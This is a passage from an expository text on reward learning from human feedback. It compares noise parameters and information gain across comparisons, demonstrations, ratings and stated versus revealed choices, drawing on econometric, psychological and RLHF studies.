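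Disagreement about alternative fuels explains much of this reversal. The second model implies that about 40% of respondents without a college education would prefer an electric car to an otherwise identical petrol car. A model with one set of weights for everybody has to treat that disagreement as noise. Since electric, natural gas and methanol cars appeared only in the hypothetical questions, the extra noise appeared only there. A robot that pools feedback from many people could make the same mistake if only one kind of feedback covers the features they disagree about.

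### Is real behaviour less noisy?

In *Estimating Recreation Benefits through Joint Estimation of Revealed and Stated Preference*, Whitehead and Lew (2016) review earlier work and write that stated choices are usually, but not always, noisier than revealed ones. They suggest that the unfamiliar task may be the reason.

Hensher, Rose and Greene (2007), in *Combining RP and SP data*, found no clear difference in scale between Australian commuters' real and hypothetical choices. They combined data on real journeys to work with hypothetical choices that included new light rail and bus lines, and allowed for differences in taste and for each person giving several answers. The scale factor for stated choices was 1.08 for buses and 1.06 for trains, and neither differed significantly from 1. For cars it was 2.96, but the standard error was larger than the estimate.

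Hensher and colleagues argued against a popular shortcut, the nested logit "trick". It puts the two sources in separate branches of a model built for another purpose and uses one of that model's existing parameters as the scale factor. The shortcut treats all answers as independent, even those from the same person. For the same commuters, the estimated value of an hour saved in the car was 3.81 Australian dollars with a nested logit model and 7.87 with the more flexible model. The way researchers model noise and taste can therefore double the estimate of how much people value something.

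The way data are prepared can also create a difference in noise between sources. Whitehead and Lew studied 204 anglers in Southeast Alaska, each of whom had answered four hypothetical questions about fishing trips. To match these answers with four real choices, they counted the site each angler visited most four times. Someone who went to Juneau on seven of 12 trips would therefore seem to go there every time. In one of their models, the hypothetical answers were far noisier than the real choices, but they acknowledge that the copying may have made the real choices look less random than they were.

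Their final model doesn't settle the question either. They interpret its positive coefficient for stated answers as a sign of extra noise, but in their formula a positive coefficient means less noise. The weights also differed in a way that a scale factor can't explain. The weight on travel cost was about ten times smaller in the hypothetical choices, perhaps because people give less attention to a cost they won't have to bear.

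There seems to be no reliable count of how often researchers reject equal weights. Keane and Wasi (2013), in *The Structure of Consumer Taste Heterogeneity in Revealed vs. Stated Preference Data*, note that many studies can't reject equal weights up to scale, but Whitehead and Lew cite a 2008 analysis of moose hunters by von Haefen and Phaneuf that did. A failure to reject is modest evidence of equal weights, particularly when the sample is small or one source hardly varies the features.

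Equal averages can also hide differences between individuals. Keane and Wasi compared supermarket purchases of frozen pizza with hypothetical choices between pizza delivery services. In the hypothetical choices, more people decided almost entirely on one or two features, and more chose almost at random. Differences in scale couldn't explain this, but the two sources covered different people and somewhat different products, which could account for part of it.

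### Noise that comes from what the learner can't see

Behaviour can look noisy even when people choose carefully. Keane and Wasi explain that the random term in these models stands for features the analyst can't observe. A shopper may know exactly why they want a particular pizza, while the analyst sees only its price and toppings.

Suppose Ruth's β is 2 in both tasks, and the river path is worth one unit more to her than the main road. When she compares the two routes on a screen, she picks the river path 88% of the time. When she drives home, she also has an errand worth one unit. On half her drives the errand is on the river path, and she goes that way 98% of the time. On the other half it is on the main road, which makes the routes equally good, so she takes the river path 50% of the time. Overall, she takes the river path on 74% of her drives. A robot that doesn't know about the errands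 will estimate a β of about 1.05 for driving, roughly half the true value.

The robot should still use the lower value, because each drive is weaker evidence of how much she likes the river path. But the value doesn't measure her carelessness, and it would rise if the robot accounted for the errands. If most of the errands were on the main road, they would also bias the estimated weights.

Hypothetical questions avoid much of this problem because the researcher decides what they contain. Brownstone and colleagues told households to assume that the vehicles were identical in everything the survey didn't list, such as safety and maintenance costs. Researchers likewise have more control over what a comparison on a screen contains than over what a driver encounters in a real city.

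### Joining valuations and choices about health

Health economists use joint estimation to combine choices with something closer to a rating. The EQ-5D questionnaire describes health in five areas: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and mood. Its newer version has five levels for each area, which gives 3,125 possible health states. Researchers use two tasks to find out how good or bad people think these states are.

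In a time trade-off, people give the number of years in full health that would be as good as, say, ten years in a particular health state. If the answer is seven, the state has a value of 0.7. In a choice task, they pick the better of two states. Trade-offs have a natural unit, with full health at 1 and death at 0, but choices between two health states don't.

A hybrid model gives both tasks the same weights and estimates a factor that converts health values into log odds of choice. Suppose severe pain lowers a state's value by 0.3 in the trade-offs and lowers the log odds of choosing it by 1.5. The factor is then 5, so a problem that lowers the value by 0.1 should lower the log odds by 0.5. As with Ruth's weights, this second problem tests the assumption that both tasks share the same weights.

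Devlin and colleagues published a model of this kind for England in 2018. Each of 996 people completed ten trade-offs and seven choices. The model had 20 weights, one for each level below the best in each of the five areas, and it valued the worst state at −0.285, which is worse than death. A later review found problems with data quality, and the body that advises the English health service on treatments recommended against using the values. Joint estimation can balance the trade-offs and the choices, but it can't correct faulty answers in either.

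### Learning which workers to trust

In reward learning, researchers have mostly estimated noise jointly for different people doing the same task. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) learn both a separate β for each online worker and the reward of every item from comparisons alone. A worker who tends to choose the worse item gets a negative β.

Their method alternates between two steps. It first holds the rewards fixed and updates every worker's β, then holds those values fixed and updates the rewards. The update for a worker is:

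β = [sum of dᵢ] / [2 × sum of κᵢ × dᵢ²]

Here dᵢ is the current estimate of how much better the worker's choice was than the option they rejected, so it is negative when the worker seems to have chosen wrongly. κᵢ is a correction that starts at one quarter if the initial β is zero. Suppose a worker judges ten pairs, each with a gap of one unit, and agrees with the current rewards on seven. The first update gives β = 4 / (2 × 2.5) = 0.8, and with the rewards held fixed, further updates approach 0.85. We would also get 0.85 if we tested the worker on ten such pairs with a known goal and they got seven right, but here the consensus of the other workers replaces the known goal.

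Shejole and colleagues fix the unit of reward by rescaling the rewards to a standard size after each round and adjusting the βs to match. They tested the method on two sets of real comparisons. In one, 4,091 workers judged which of two faces was older. In the other, 624 workers judged which of two passages was harder to read. They scored the results against the correct order, taken from known ages and reading levels. CrowdBT, in the last row, is an older method that gives each worker a probability of answering in reverse.

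| Method | Faces in the right order | Passages in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Same β for all workers | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Separate β for each worker | 79.21% | 69.59% |
| CrowdBT | 79.17% | 70.02% |

The gains are small, especially for faces. One likely reason is that the face data set already excluded workers who failed on obvious pairs. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, up to 44% of the workforce, the methods that modelled reliability held up much better than the one with a shared β. Separate β values are most useful when reliability varies a lot.

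The consensus can also be wrong. If most workers miss the same fault, the few who notice it will get a lower β.

The same mathematics could treat Ruth's comparisons and her driving as two workers. Among thousands of workers, a careless one stands out even if nobody knows the right answers. But two sources can't form a majority, so the robot would have to rely on how consistently each source favours the features they share.

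### Noise levels in methods that combine feedback

Several recent methods give each kind or set of feedback its own formula or noise level. None of the methods in the table learns separate noise levels for comparisons and demonstrations from real people.

| Study | Feedback | Noise levels | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shejole and colleagues | Comparisons | Learned for each worker | Yes, plus simulated spammers |
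| Merker and colleagues | Two sets of demonstrations | A high and a low value, tuned in simulation | 12 people |
| Baur and colleagues | Demonstrations, comparisons, ratings, stops | Fixed | No |
| Metz and colleagues | Six kinds | Fixed, with simulated errors added | No |

To isolate the effect of their separate values of β for attended and neglected features, Merker and colleagues trained the learner twice on the demonstrations that people gave after the robot had named the neglected feature. The score rose by 0.021 with separate values and fell by 0.017 with a single value. When they used separate values for all three ways of asking, the differences between the three were no longer significant. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the noise model rather than from better demonstrations.

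This is encouraging, but the study tested a best case, in which the robot always named the right feature and the learner therefore always knew which β to lower. Some evidence also suggests that the β values matched people's behaviour. After the robot named a feature, people became less consistent about the others, as a low β for those features implies.

In MAVRL, β plays much the same role as hand-set weights for the different kinds of feedback, although Baur and colleagues describe the method as free of such weights. They set β's values in advance, but also tested what happens when those values are badly wrong. In two grid worlds, they gave the learner one simulated demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. They made one kind of feedback much noisier than the learner assumed and left the others unchanged.

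| Feedback made noisier | True β | Assumed β | Share of normal performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 0.01 | 5 | 90% in both worlds |
| Demonstrations | 0.1 | 10 | 38% and 50% |

One nearly random demonstration did more damage than 64 nearly random comparisons. One reason may be that a demonstration consists of many actions, and with an assumed β of 10 the learner treats nearly all of them as deliberate. With a correct β for the demonstration, it could have relied on the other three kinds of feedback. But Baur and colleagues didn't run the test with the correct β, so we can't tell how much performance a learned value would have restored. They averaged only ten runs, and the results for demonstrations have standard errors of 13 to 17 percentage points.

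Metz and colleagues train a separate reward function on each of six kinds of feedback (ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of features, and preferences between such descriptions) and then combine the results, instead of combining the feedback in a single likelihood. They treat a demonstration as a comparison that it wins against random behaviour, so the formula has no separate noise level for carrying out the task.

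Training reward functions separately doesn't remove the problem of scale, because they may come out in different units. When Baur and colleagues averaged separately trained reward functions, the resulting behaviour earned 55% of the best return in one grid world and 60% in a simulated moon landing. Their joint method, with fixed noise levels, earned 100% and 94%. The joint method had the right β from the start because the researchers had chosen the noise of their simulated people, but it would have to estimate Ruth's.

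## What if comparing and demonstrating differ in more than noise?

A robot that uses separate values of β for Ruth's drives and her comparisons still assumes that both are noisy reports of the same reward function. But the task itself might change what she acts on. Suppose that in task k she acts on this number instead of the true reward:

number acted on = cₖ × r(option) + leanₖ(option)

Here cₖ is a positive constant that scales every difference in reward. The lean is a tendency towards some options that is unrelated to how much she wants them. Inside the softmax, cₖ multiplies β, so a separate β for each task can absorb cₖ completely, but no value of β can do the same for the lean.

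### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known example of a systematic difference comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered 173 students pairs of bets with about the same average payout. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The big-prize bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose one bet from each pair. About an hour later, they stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

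The 173 students chose the safe bet 51% of the time but priced the big-prize bet higher 88% of the time. Of these students, 127 priced the big-prize bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe one. The table shows how often people contradicted themselves in each direction, in this experiment and two others.

| Experiment | Chose the safe bet, priced the other higher | Chose the big-prize bet, priced the other higher |
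|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets, 173 people | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets, 66 people | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| Selling prices, bets played for money, 14 people | 32.1% | 4.8% |

Random error wouldn't favour one direction so strongly. Even if coin tosses had decided the prices in the first experiment, the two figures would have been about 25.5% and 24.5%. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing, and no parameter values fitted the data from any of the three experiments.

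Separate values of β for prices and choices would mislead a learner here. To explain both an 88% majority in the prices and an even split in the choices with a single gap in reward, it would have to set β for choices to about zero, as if the students had priced carefully and chosen at random. Yet they rated their preferences as fairly strong (2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4), and no weaker when their prices contradicted them. Lichtenstein and Slovic also interviewed a student who chose the same safe bet over another three times out of three. Both bets paid about 385 points on average, but he priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the other at 500, 650 and 550.

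In the second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, different features mattered for choosing and for pricing. When the big-prize bet also had the larger possible loss, people chose the safe bet 73% of the time, compared with 34% when it didn't. The size of the loss made no such difference to prices. The ratio between the two prizes correlated with how many people priced the big-prize bet higher (0.55) but not with how many chose it. The choice modellers' test for equal weights is meant to catch this kind of mismatch.

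### Why do prices and choices disagree?

Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting down, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. Pricing a safe bet this way takes hardly any adjustment, but pricing a big-prize bet takes a lot. In the first experiment, selling prices averaged 7 cents below the bets' average payout for the safe bets and $3.56 above it for the big-prize bets.

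Circular preferences could also explain the reversal. Someone might prefer the big-prize bet to $5, $5 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the big-prize bet, and so produce the reversal while reporting every preference accurately. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, tested this by asking people to choose repeatedly between a bet and various sums of money, then inferring each bet's value from those choices. The reversals largely disappeared, and the few that remained were small. When the same people stated values directly, they reversed strongly in the usual direction. This rules out circular preferences as the main cause and suggests that choices agree with each other much better than with stated values.

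People's uncertainty about their own values may also contribute, much as in Shubatt and Yang's account of why people overprice long shots. Loomes and Pogrebna describe several models in which random error produces some asymmetry in this direction, so lopsided noise may explain part of the pattern.

Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that, under certain conditions, people seem to add their impressions of a bet's chance of winning and its prize when they rate how attractive it is, but multiply them when they set a price. Suppose one bet scores 0.9 for its chance and 0.3 for its prize, and another scores 0.4 and 0.7. Adding favours the first bet (1.2 against 1.1), while multiplying favours the second (0.28 against 0.27). This explanation is more hopeful for a learner because the impressions are the same in both tasks, so a learner that knew both rules could recover them.

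In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) found that patrons of a Las Vegas casino, like students playing for imaginary money, reversed their preferences and used different strategies for choosing and pricing. Economists expected better incentives to remove the effect, but Loomes and Pogrebna note that it has been easy to replicate and hard to eliminate.

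### Drivers who want a gentler car

Prices are closer to ratings than to demonstrations. The nearest evidence on demonstrations comes from *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018). Fifteen students drove a simulated car along a 9.6-mile track. In a later session they rode as passengers through four situations from the track, each in four driving styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers didn't tell the students that one of the styles was their own, and changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that they wouldn't recognise it.

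Nine of the 15 drivers preferred a different style to their own in at least one situation. On average, they preferred a significantly more defensive style (p = 0.012), but that p-value is too small because the calculation treats about 60 ratings from 15 people as independent. The difference was significant in only two of the four situations. In one of the others, several drivers had kept a larger distance than the "defensive" car, and people on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own.

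Careless ratings probably don't explain the overall shift. Judging by Basu and colleagues' scores for each style, someone who picked among the four at random would have ended up with a slightly more aggressive car than their own in three of the four situations. The simulator could explain part of the shift, since some participants struggled with the steering and brakes and may have driven less gently than they intended.

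Participants mostly preferred the style they believed was theirs. The style they perceived as their own had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they preferred, but only 0.40 with their actual style. Depending on the situation, between 46% and 67% of participants failed to identify their own driving. If Ruth says she wants the robot to drive as she does, she may sincerely mean a gentler style than the one in the recordings.

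A low β for driving would make the robot less certain that she likes small gaps between vehicles, but her drives would still be evidence that she does, and more drives would strengthen that evidence. Asking her about finished drives would help more. The study measured preferences with ratings, though, so it doesn't show how these drivers would have answered comparisons.

People may also change their behaviour because they know a learner is watching. In 2016, Ho and colleagues reported that people act differently when they demonstrate a task to teach it than when they simply do it. Suppose Ruth normally takes a quiet lane only if it adds less than a minute. To show the robot that she values quiet, she takes the lane even though it adds five. A robot that expects such exaggeration can learn quickly that quiet matters to her, but one that thinks she is just driving home will conclude that the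 quiet lane is worth at least five minutes to her. If the robot treats her detour as a mistake and lowers β, it discards the information she meant to give it.

### Do ratings and comparisons of the same answers disagree?

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings and comparisons for 500 pairs of answers from a language model. Thirteen people rated single answers from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared the answers in pairs, with the option of calling them equal. After the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons, the two groups disagreed on 59% of the pairs.

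That sounds like strong evidence of two different standards, but most of the disagreement involved ties:

| Verdicts of the two groups | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both preferred the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both called the answers equal | 13.3% |
| Only one group called them equal | 45.0% |
| They preferred opposite answers | 14.2% |

People also disagree when they all do the same task. Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, giving half a point when only one side called the answers equal. Scoring the table the same way gives 63.1% agreement between people who rated and people who compared, which is about the same as among people who all compared. Each group's verdict in the table pooled three people, which should have raised agreement somewhat, so there may still be a small real difference between the tasks.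 But ordinary noise and differences in taste could account for most of the 59%.

Bansal and colleagues suspect that people look for different qualities when they rate answers than when they compare them. They write in their abstract that people rate denser answers higher but care more about accuracy when comparing. In the example they discuss in detail, however, the people who compared preferred the denser answer and the people who rated marked it down, so even if the tasks do differ, it is unclear which one favors denser answers.

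A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers used GPT-3.5-Turbo, a language model, to produce ratings and comparisons, trained a reward function on each, and used each function to pick the best of 64 answers to a prompt. People then judged the picks against answers from a reference model. When they judged by comparing, selection based on comparisons raised the share of wins by 11.2 percentage points, and selection based on ratings raised it by 5.3. When they judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0. If human ratings were simply noisier, both gains should have shrunk by a similar proportion, but only the gain from comparison-based selection shrank much. With 553 prompts, each share has a margin of error of up to about four points, so the result is suggestive but far from certain.

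*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* also tested its six data sets from Shah and colleagues together. The test compares how often each item beats each other item in the direct comparisons and in those converted from scores. It then shuffles the answers between the two groups many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. With 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 converted ones, the difference was significant (p = 0.003).

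But a difference in noise alone could produce this result. If people make more mistakes when scoring, the distributions differ even though everyone is judging the same thing. To find a systematic bias, researchers would first have to allow the noise to differ, then test whether the remaining pattern is the same.

### When a false belief spoils only the demonstration

Some errors affect one kind of feedback but not another. Ghosal and colleagues point out that a false belief about how the world responds will distort a demonstration, because the person has to plan. It has no effect on a comparison of two finished trajectories, because the person can already see both outcomes.

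Suppose the river path is worth one unit more to Ruth than the main road if the gate is open, and three units less if she finds it shut and has to turn back. The gate is always open, but she thinks there is a 50% chance that it is shut. She therefore values the river path at one unit less than the main road:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1

| Ruth's β | Drives along the river | Picks the river path when shown both finished routes |
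|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 73% |
| 3 | 5% | 95% |

Her driving becomes more misleading as she drives more carefully. If the robot calibrates β on a known goal with the same gate on the route, the best-fitting value is zero, and the robot will rightly ignore her drives. Calibrating on streets without gates gives a high β instead, so the robot will trust her completely when she avoids the river.

Comparisons avoid this error only if the person comparing can see the outcomes. If the robot shows Ruth two planned routes on a map, she has to imagine what will happen at the gate, so her false belief matters again. The same applies when someone chooses between two pieces of advice whose results haven't happened yet.

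### Simulated people who plan badly

Ghosal and colleagues simulated three kinds of bias to see whether a fitted β could make up for them. Each simulated person applied the softmax, with β = 1, to a distorted idea of what their actions were worth.

| Simulated person | How they value an action | Did fitting β help with demonstrations? |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | Later rewards shrink by a factor γ at each step | Yes |
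| Peak-focused | The larger of the reward now and a weighted average of that reward and the value of what follows | Yes |
| Optimistic or pessimistic | True probabilities multiplied by exp(τ × value of the outcome), then rescaled to add up to 1 | No |

A positive τ makes good outcomes seem more likely than they are, and a negative τ makes them seem less likely. Even where fitting β helped, a large gap often remained between the fitted learner and the oracle, which knew the exact bias. For short-sighted people, fitting β also helped with comparisons but made no significant difference with emergency stops.

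In another test, the simulated demonstrators were both short-sighted and peak-focused. Regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 for the oracle, so fitting this one parameter closed about four-fifths of the gap between the default and the oracle. The standard errors are large (0.12, 0.08 and 0.10), so fitting probably helps, but this is not firmly established, and the remaining gap to the oracle could be due to chance.

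### When can a noise level stand in for a bias?

The default β of 1 was correct for the random part of these people's behaviour. A different value can still work better, because some biases shrink differences in reward much as noise does.

If every reward is two steps ahead, a short-sighted driver with γ = 0.5 discounts each one to a quarter of its size and behaves exactly like a far-sighted driver with a quarter of the β. Only cₖ has changed, so a fitted β corrects the bias perfectly. But if quiet streets are one step ahead and shady ones three, quiet is discounted to a half and shade to an eighth. A driver who values both equally then seems to value quiet four times as much as shade. In the tile world used by Ghosal and colleagues, every colour can appear near or far, which probably evened out much of this distortion.

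Optimism can reverse the order of the options. Suppose a short cut gains a driver two units half the time and loses four the other half, for an average loss of one unit. An optimistic driver with τ = 1 treats the good outcome as 99.8% certain and values the short cut at almost two units. A learner that uses the real odds will infer that the driver likes something about the short cut itself, whatever positive β it uses.

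Ghosal and colleagues looked for ways to predict whether fitting β would work. They checked whether the fitted β stayed the same across goals, since a value from calibration is useful only if it carries over to new ones. The fitted β was nearly constant for short-sighted people but varied more for optimists. They also checked how closely any softmax could match the biased behaviour.

Neither sign was reliable. With γ = 0.1, the fitted β hardly varied and the softmax matched the behaviour well, yet the learner still did worse than the oracle. Someone that short-sighted reacts to little beyond the next tile, so nearly all the candidate reward functions explained the behaviour about equally well. For fitting β to work, the true reward function must therefore also explain the person's behaviour clearly better than the other candidates. Researchers can check this in simulations, but checking it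 is much harder with real people whose goals and biases are both unknown.

### Lowering β for answers that look biased

A recent proposal gives each comparison its own β. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask a language model to judge how likely it is that a person's choice reflects a known bias, such as anchoring on the first piece of information. They then set:

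β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

D is the judge's estimate, from 0 to 1. θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k determines how sharply it falls. For example, with θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. The judge looks at both the question and the option the person chose, so a person who avoids the trap in a tricky question keeps a high β.

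Horter and colleagues tested this on questions where one answer was correct and another reflected a bias. They simulated human feedback that favored the biased answer three times out of four and trained language models on it. On the larger set, with about 29,000 questions, the model gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time. The same model scored 42.4% before this training and about 2% after training with a fixed β.

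Because answers count in proportion to their β, one correct answer outweighs three biased ones if its β is more than three times as large. The judge's verdicts therefore determine which side wins, and the results depended heavily on how well it detected bias. For the 21 types of bias that it detected more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with training at a fixed β. For the four types where it did little better than guessing, accuracy rose by one point at most. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but not with training on the judge's verdicts alone, so it is unclear how much the simulated human answers contributed.

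The method also needs some people to avoid the bias. If everyone picks the biased answer, a low β makes the learner less confident in the wrong preference but gives it no evidence for the right one. Many of Ruth's choices also have no correct answer to check against. If she always picks the first route on the screen, a judge may suspect a bias towards the first option, but she may just like those routes better. Showing her the same pairs in the opposite order would distinguish the two explanations without asking a language model to guess what she wants.

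## Does the less noisy kind of feedback always teach more?

Ruth may answer comparisons almost perfectly and still teach the robot less with each answer than with each erratic drive home. A comparison has only two possible answers, so it gives the robot at most one bit of information, as much as the result of a fair coin toss. A drive shows one route out of a vast number, so it can give many bits. Noise reduces the information from both by different amounts.

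### Measuring what an answer teaches

The usual measure is information gain, which is how much an answer reduces the robot's uncertainty on average. Entropy measures the uncertainty:

H = −[sum of P(r) × log₂ P(r) over every reward function r]

information gain = H before the answer − average H after it

Suppose the robot thinks Ruth is equally likely to prefer the river path by one unit or the main road by one unit. It starts with one bit of uncertainty. If her β is 1, her answer leaves the robot 73% sure of her preference. That is 0.84 bits of uncertainty, so the robot gains 0.16 bits. If her β is 3, it gains 0.72 bits.

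Suppose Ruth's drive home passes ten junctions, and her choice at each depends on a different preference that the robot knows nothing about. With β = 1, each choice gives 0.16 bits and the whole drive gives 1.6. A single comparison gives at most one bit, even from someone who never makes a mistake. But if all ten choices depend on the same preference for or against the river, there is only one bit to learn from the whole drive.

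### Where the order switches

Ghosal and colleagues calculated information gain in their tile world for simulated people with the same β in every task. For each kind of feedback, they used the best question the robot could ask. Demonstrations gave the most information when β was high, but comparisons gave more when it was low. The second result surprised the researchers because a demonstration is a choice among all possible routes.

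They explain the switch with a toy model in which some options reveal much more than others. In a simplified version, the robot knows that Ruth wants exactly one of four things, but not whether it is a quiet route, a busy one, a shady one or a sunny one. Each drive is a single choice among 20 routes, with one extreme and four mild routes for each wish. If she wants quiet, the quietest route is worth 1 to her and the mildly quiet ones 0.25. The busiest is worth −1, the mildly busy ones −0.25, and the ten routes that differ only in shade are worth 0.

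| β in both tasks | Information from a drive | Information from the best comparison | Drives that take an extreme route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 bits | 0.08 bits | 21% |
| 1 | 0.09 bits | 0.24 bits | 24% |
| 2 | 0.40 bits | 0.47 bits | 36% |
| 3 | 0.88 bits | 0.72 bits | 55% |
| 5 | 1.70 bits | 0.94 bits | 87% |

When Ruth is very noisy, she tends to drive mild routes simply because there are so many of them, and the robot learns little about what she wants from a mild route. In a comparison, the robot can leave those out and offer only the quietest and busiest routes, but it learns nothing from her answer if she cares about shade. As β rises and her choices become less noisy, she drives the extreme routes more often, and the robot can then learn from a single drive both which feature matters to her and whether she wants more or less of it.

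This drawback disappears if the robot already knows that only traffic matters. Ghosal and colleagues show that, in their model, a comparison then teaches more than a demonstration at every finite β above zero, as long as there are some mild options to exclude.

The β at which the order switches is meaningful only within a particular environment. The same β can also produce different error rates in comparisons and demonstrations, because it applies to whole routes in a comparison and to single actions in a demonstration. At β = 0.1, someone picks the better of two routes 73% of the time if they differ by ten units, but takes the better of two turns only 52% of the time if they differ by one unit. The robot can look for pairs of routes that differ a lot, which probably explains part of the advantage of comparisons in the tile world.

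The amount of feedback matters too, even without noise. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) examines people who never err and measures how many reward functions remain possible. Five demonstrations ruled out more reward functions than five answers of any other kind. With unlimited answers, comparisons ruled out the most, followed by corrections and then demonstrations. Perfect demonstrations show only the best behaviour, however many there are, whereas comparisons can also show which of two bad routes is worse. That knowledge may not help on Ruth's own streets, but it could matter if the robot moves to a city where the good routes don't exist.

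### Choosing questions and reading answers

A robot that chooses its own questions uses β twice, first to predict which question will teach it most and then to interpret the answer. Suppose the robot in the example assumes β = 3 for both driving and comparing. It expects to learn more from a drive than from a comparison, so it asks for a drive. If Ruth's β is really 0.5 for driving and 5 for comparing, the robot learns at most 0.02 bits, when it could have learned 0.94 from a comparison.

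The same thing went wrong in the simulations described earlier, where Ghosal and colleagues set the true β to 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons but used a default of 1. Across their tests, using the correct β mattered most for choosing questions when the default made the wrong kind of feedback look best, and for interpreting answers when the default was far too high.

Misinterpreting Ruth's answers is also easier to fix than choosing the wrong questions. If the robot later gets a better estimate of β, it can reinterpret all her old answers, but it can't give back the time she spent on useless questions.

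### Demonstrations first, comparisons afterwards?

Many systems learn from demonstrations first and then use comparisons to refine the result. Ghosal and colleagues argue against making this a general rule, because comparisons can teach more from the start if the demonstrator is very noisy. But their toy model also supports that order when demonstrations are reasonably good. A drive can show the robot that Ruth cares about traffic rather than shade, and once it knows that, comparisons are the better choice.

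*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) compared the recipe, on simulated feedback only, with LEOPARD, a method that uses both kinds of feedback throughout training. The recipe used an older method, DeepIRL, for the demonstrations. "Half of each" in the table means half the full number of demonstrations and of comparisons. The figures are the true rewards earned after training, on a different scale for each task. Those for DeepIRL are the best of four settings.

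| Task | LEOPARD, comparisons only | LEOPARD, demonstrations only | LEOPARD, half of each | Older method, demonstrations only | Older method, half of each in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (running) | 4,960 | 5,020 | 5,650 | 1,790 | 1,540 |
| Cliff Walking | −252 | 580 | 670 | 849 | 1 |
| Lunar Lander | −163 | −34 | −140 | −159 | −1,720 |
| Ant (four-legged walking) | 1,510 | 3,000 | 2,630 | 1,780 | −766 |

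In every task, learning from demonstrations and comparisons at once beat learning from demonstrations first and comparisons second. In Half Cheetah, most of the gap was already there when both methods used only demonstrations, so that much came from the method rather than the order. In the other three tasks, replacing half of the demonstrations with later comparisons ruined the older method's results but did LEOPARD little harm. Brown and colleagues suggest that a learner trained in sequence may forget what it learned only from the demonstrations.

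No mixture was best in every test. Demonstrations alone did best in Lunar Lander and Ant, and half of each did best in Half Cheetah, though by little more than the margin of error. In Cliff Walking the best result, 883, came from adding demonstrations of what not to do. The tests favoured demonstrations because these came from well-trained programs, while the simulated comparisons contained random errors. Brown and colleagues also chose the full amounts so that LEOPARD would do moderately well with either kind alone, which means the results don't show which kind would take a person less effort.

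Another problem with human demonstrations is that people neglect some features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) follows up the same researchers' earlier coffee cup study. A robot trained with the usual method begins its comparisons with everything it inferred from the demonstrations, including wrong conclusions about the neglected features, and uses its first questions to correct them.

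Their version uses the demonstrations to learn only about the features people attended to, which amounts to setting β to zero for the neglected ones. It also assumes that features a language model classifies as irrelevant have weights near zero. In simulations with ten demonstrations, this improved the score by 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement in any one set-up was 30.8%, after four comparisons. So demonstrations can come first, provided the robot ignores what they imply about the neglected features.

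Merker and colleagues then had 12 people answer ten comparisons for each of two tasks. Correcting the starting point and telling people which feature to focus on each improved what the robot learned. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so this study doesn't show how well these methods would work if the robot had to find those features itself. In simulations with a single neglected feature, focusing on that feature helped at first but later made the results worse, because the answers no longer showed how to weigh it against the others.

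### Is a score worth more than a comparison?

A score out of 100 seems to contain far more information than a choice between two options. But Shah and colleagues proved that the error shrinks at the same rate for both. Suppose people give n answers about d items, spread evenly over the items or pairs, and the errors follow a bell curve. If n is large enough, the average squared error per item is:

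scoring: σₛ² × d / n

comparing: C × σ꜀² × d / n

Here σₛ is the standard deviation of the error in one score, and σ꜀ is the standard deviation of the error in the difference between two items when someone compares them. C depends on how far apart the items can be relative to σ꜀, but not on the number of items or answers. Doubling the number of answers halves the error with either method, so which method is better depends on their relative noise and not on whether there are 1,000 answers or 100,000.

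The theorem gives only limits for C, so it doesn't establish where the dividing line is. If the items range from −1 to 1 and σ꜀ is 1, C could be anywhere between about 0.00002 and 10,000. The upper limit guarantees that comparing is better only if a score is more than 100 times as noisy as a comparison. Shah and colleagues (2015) leave tighter limits to future work.

For many items of nearly equal worth, a standard large-sample calculation gives C ≈ 0.79. Comparisons then teach more than scores even if both are equally noisy, because each comparison provides evidence about two items. C is larger when the items are far apart, because someone who nearly always picks the better item reveals the order but little about the size of the gap. At a gap of twice the noise, one comparison provides only about a fifth as much information about the gap as when the items are almost equal.

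If looking at the items takes most of the time, it is fairer to set 100 comparisons against 200 scores. That halves the error from scoring, so with equal noise scoring has the lower error, 0.5 against 0.79 for comparisons. This calculation could be more relevant for long videos or essays.

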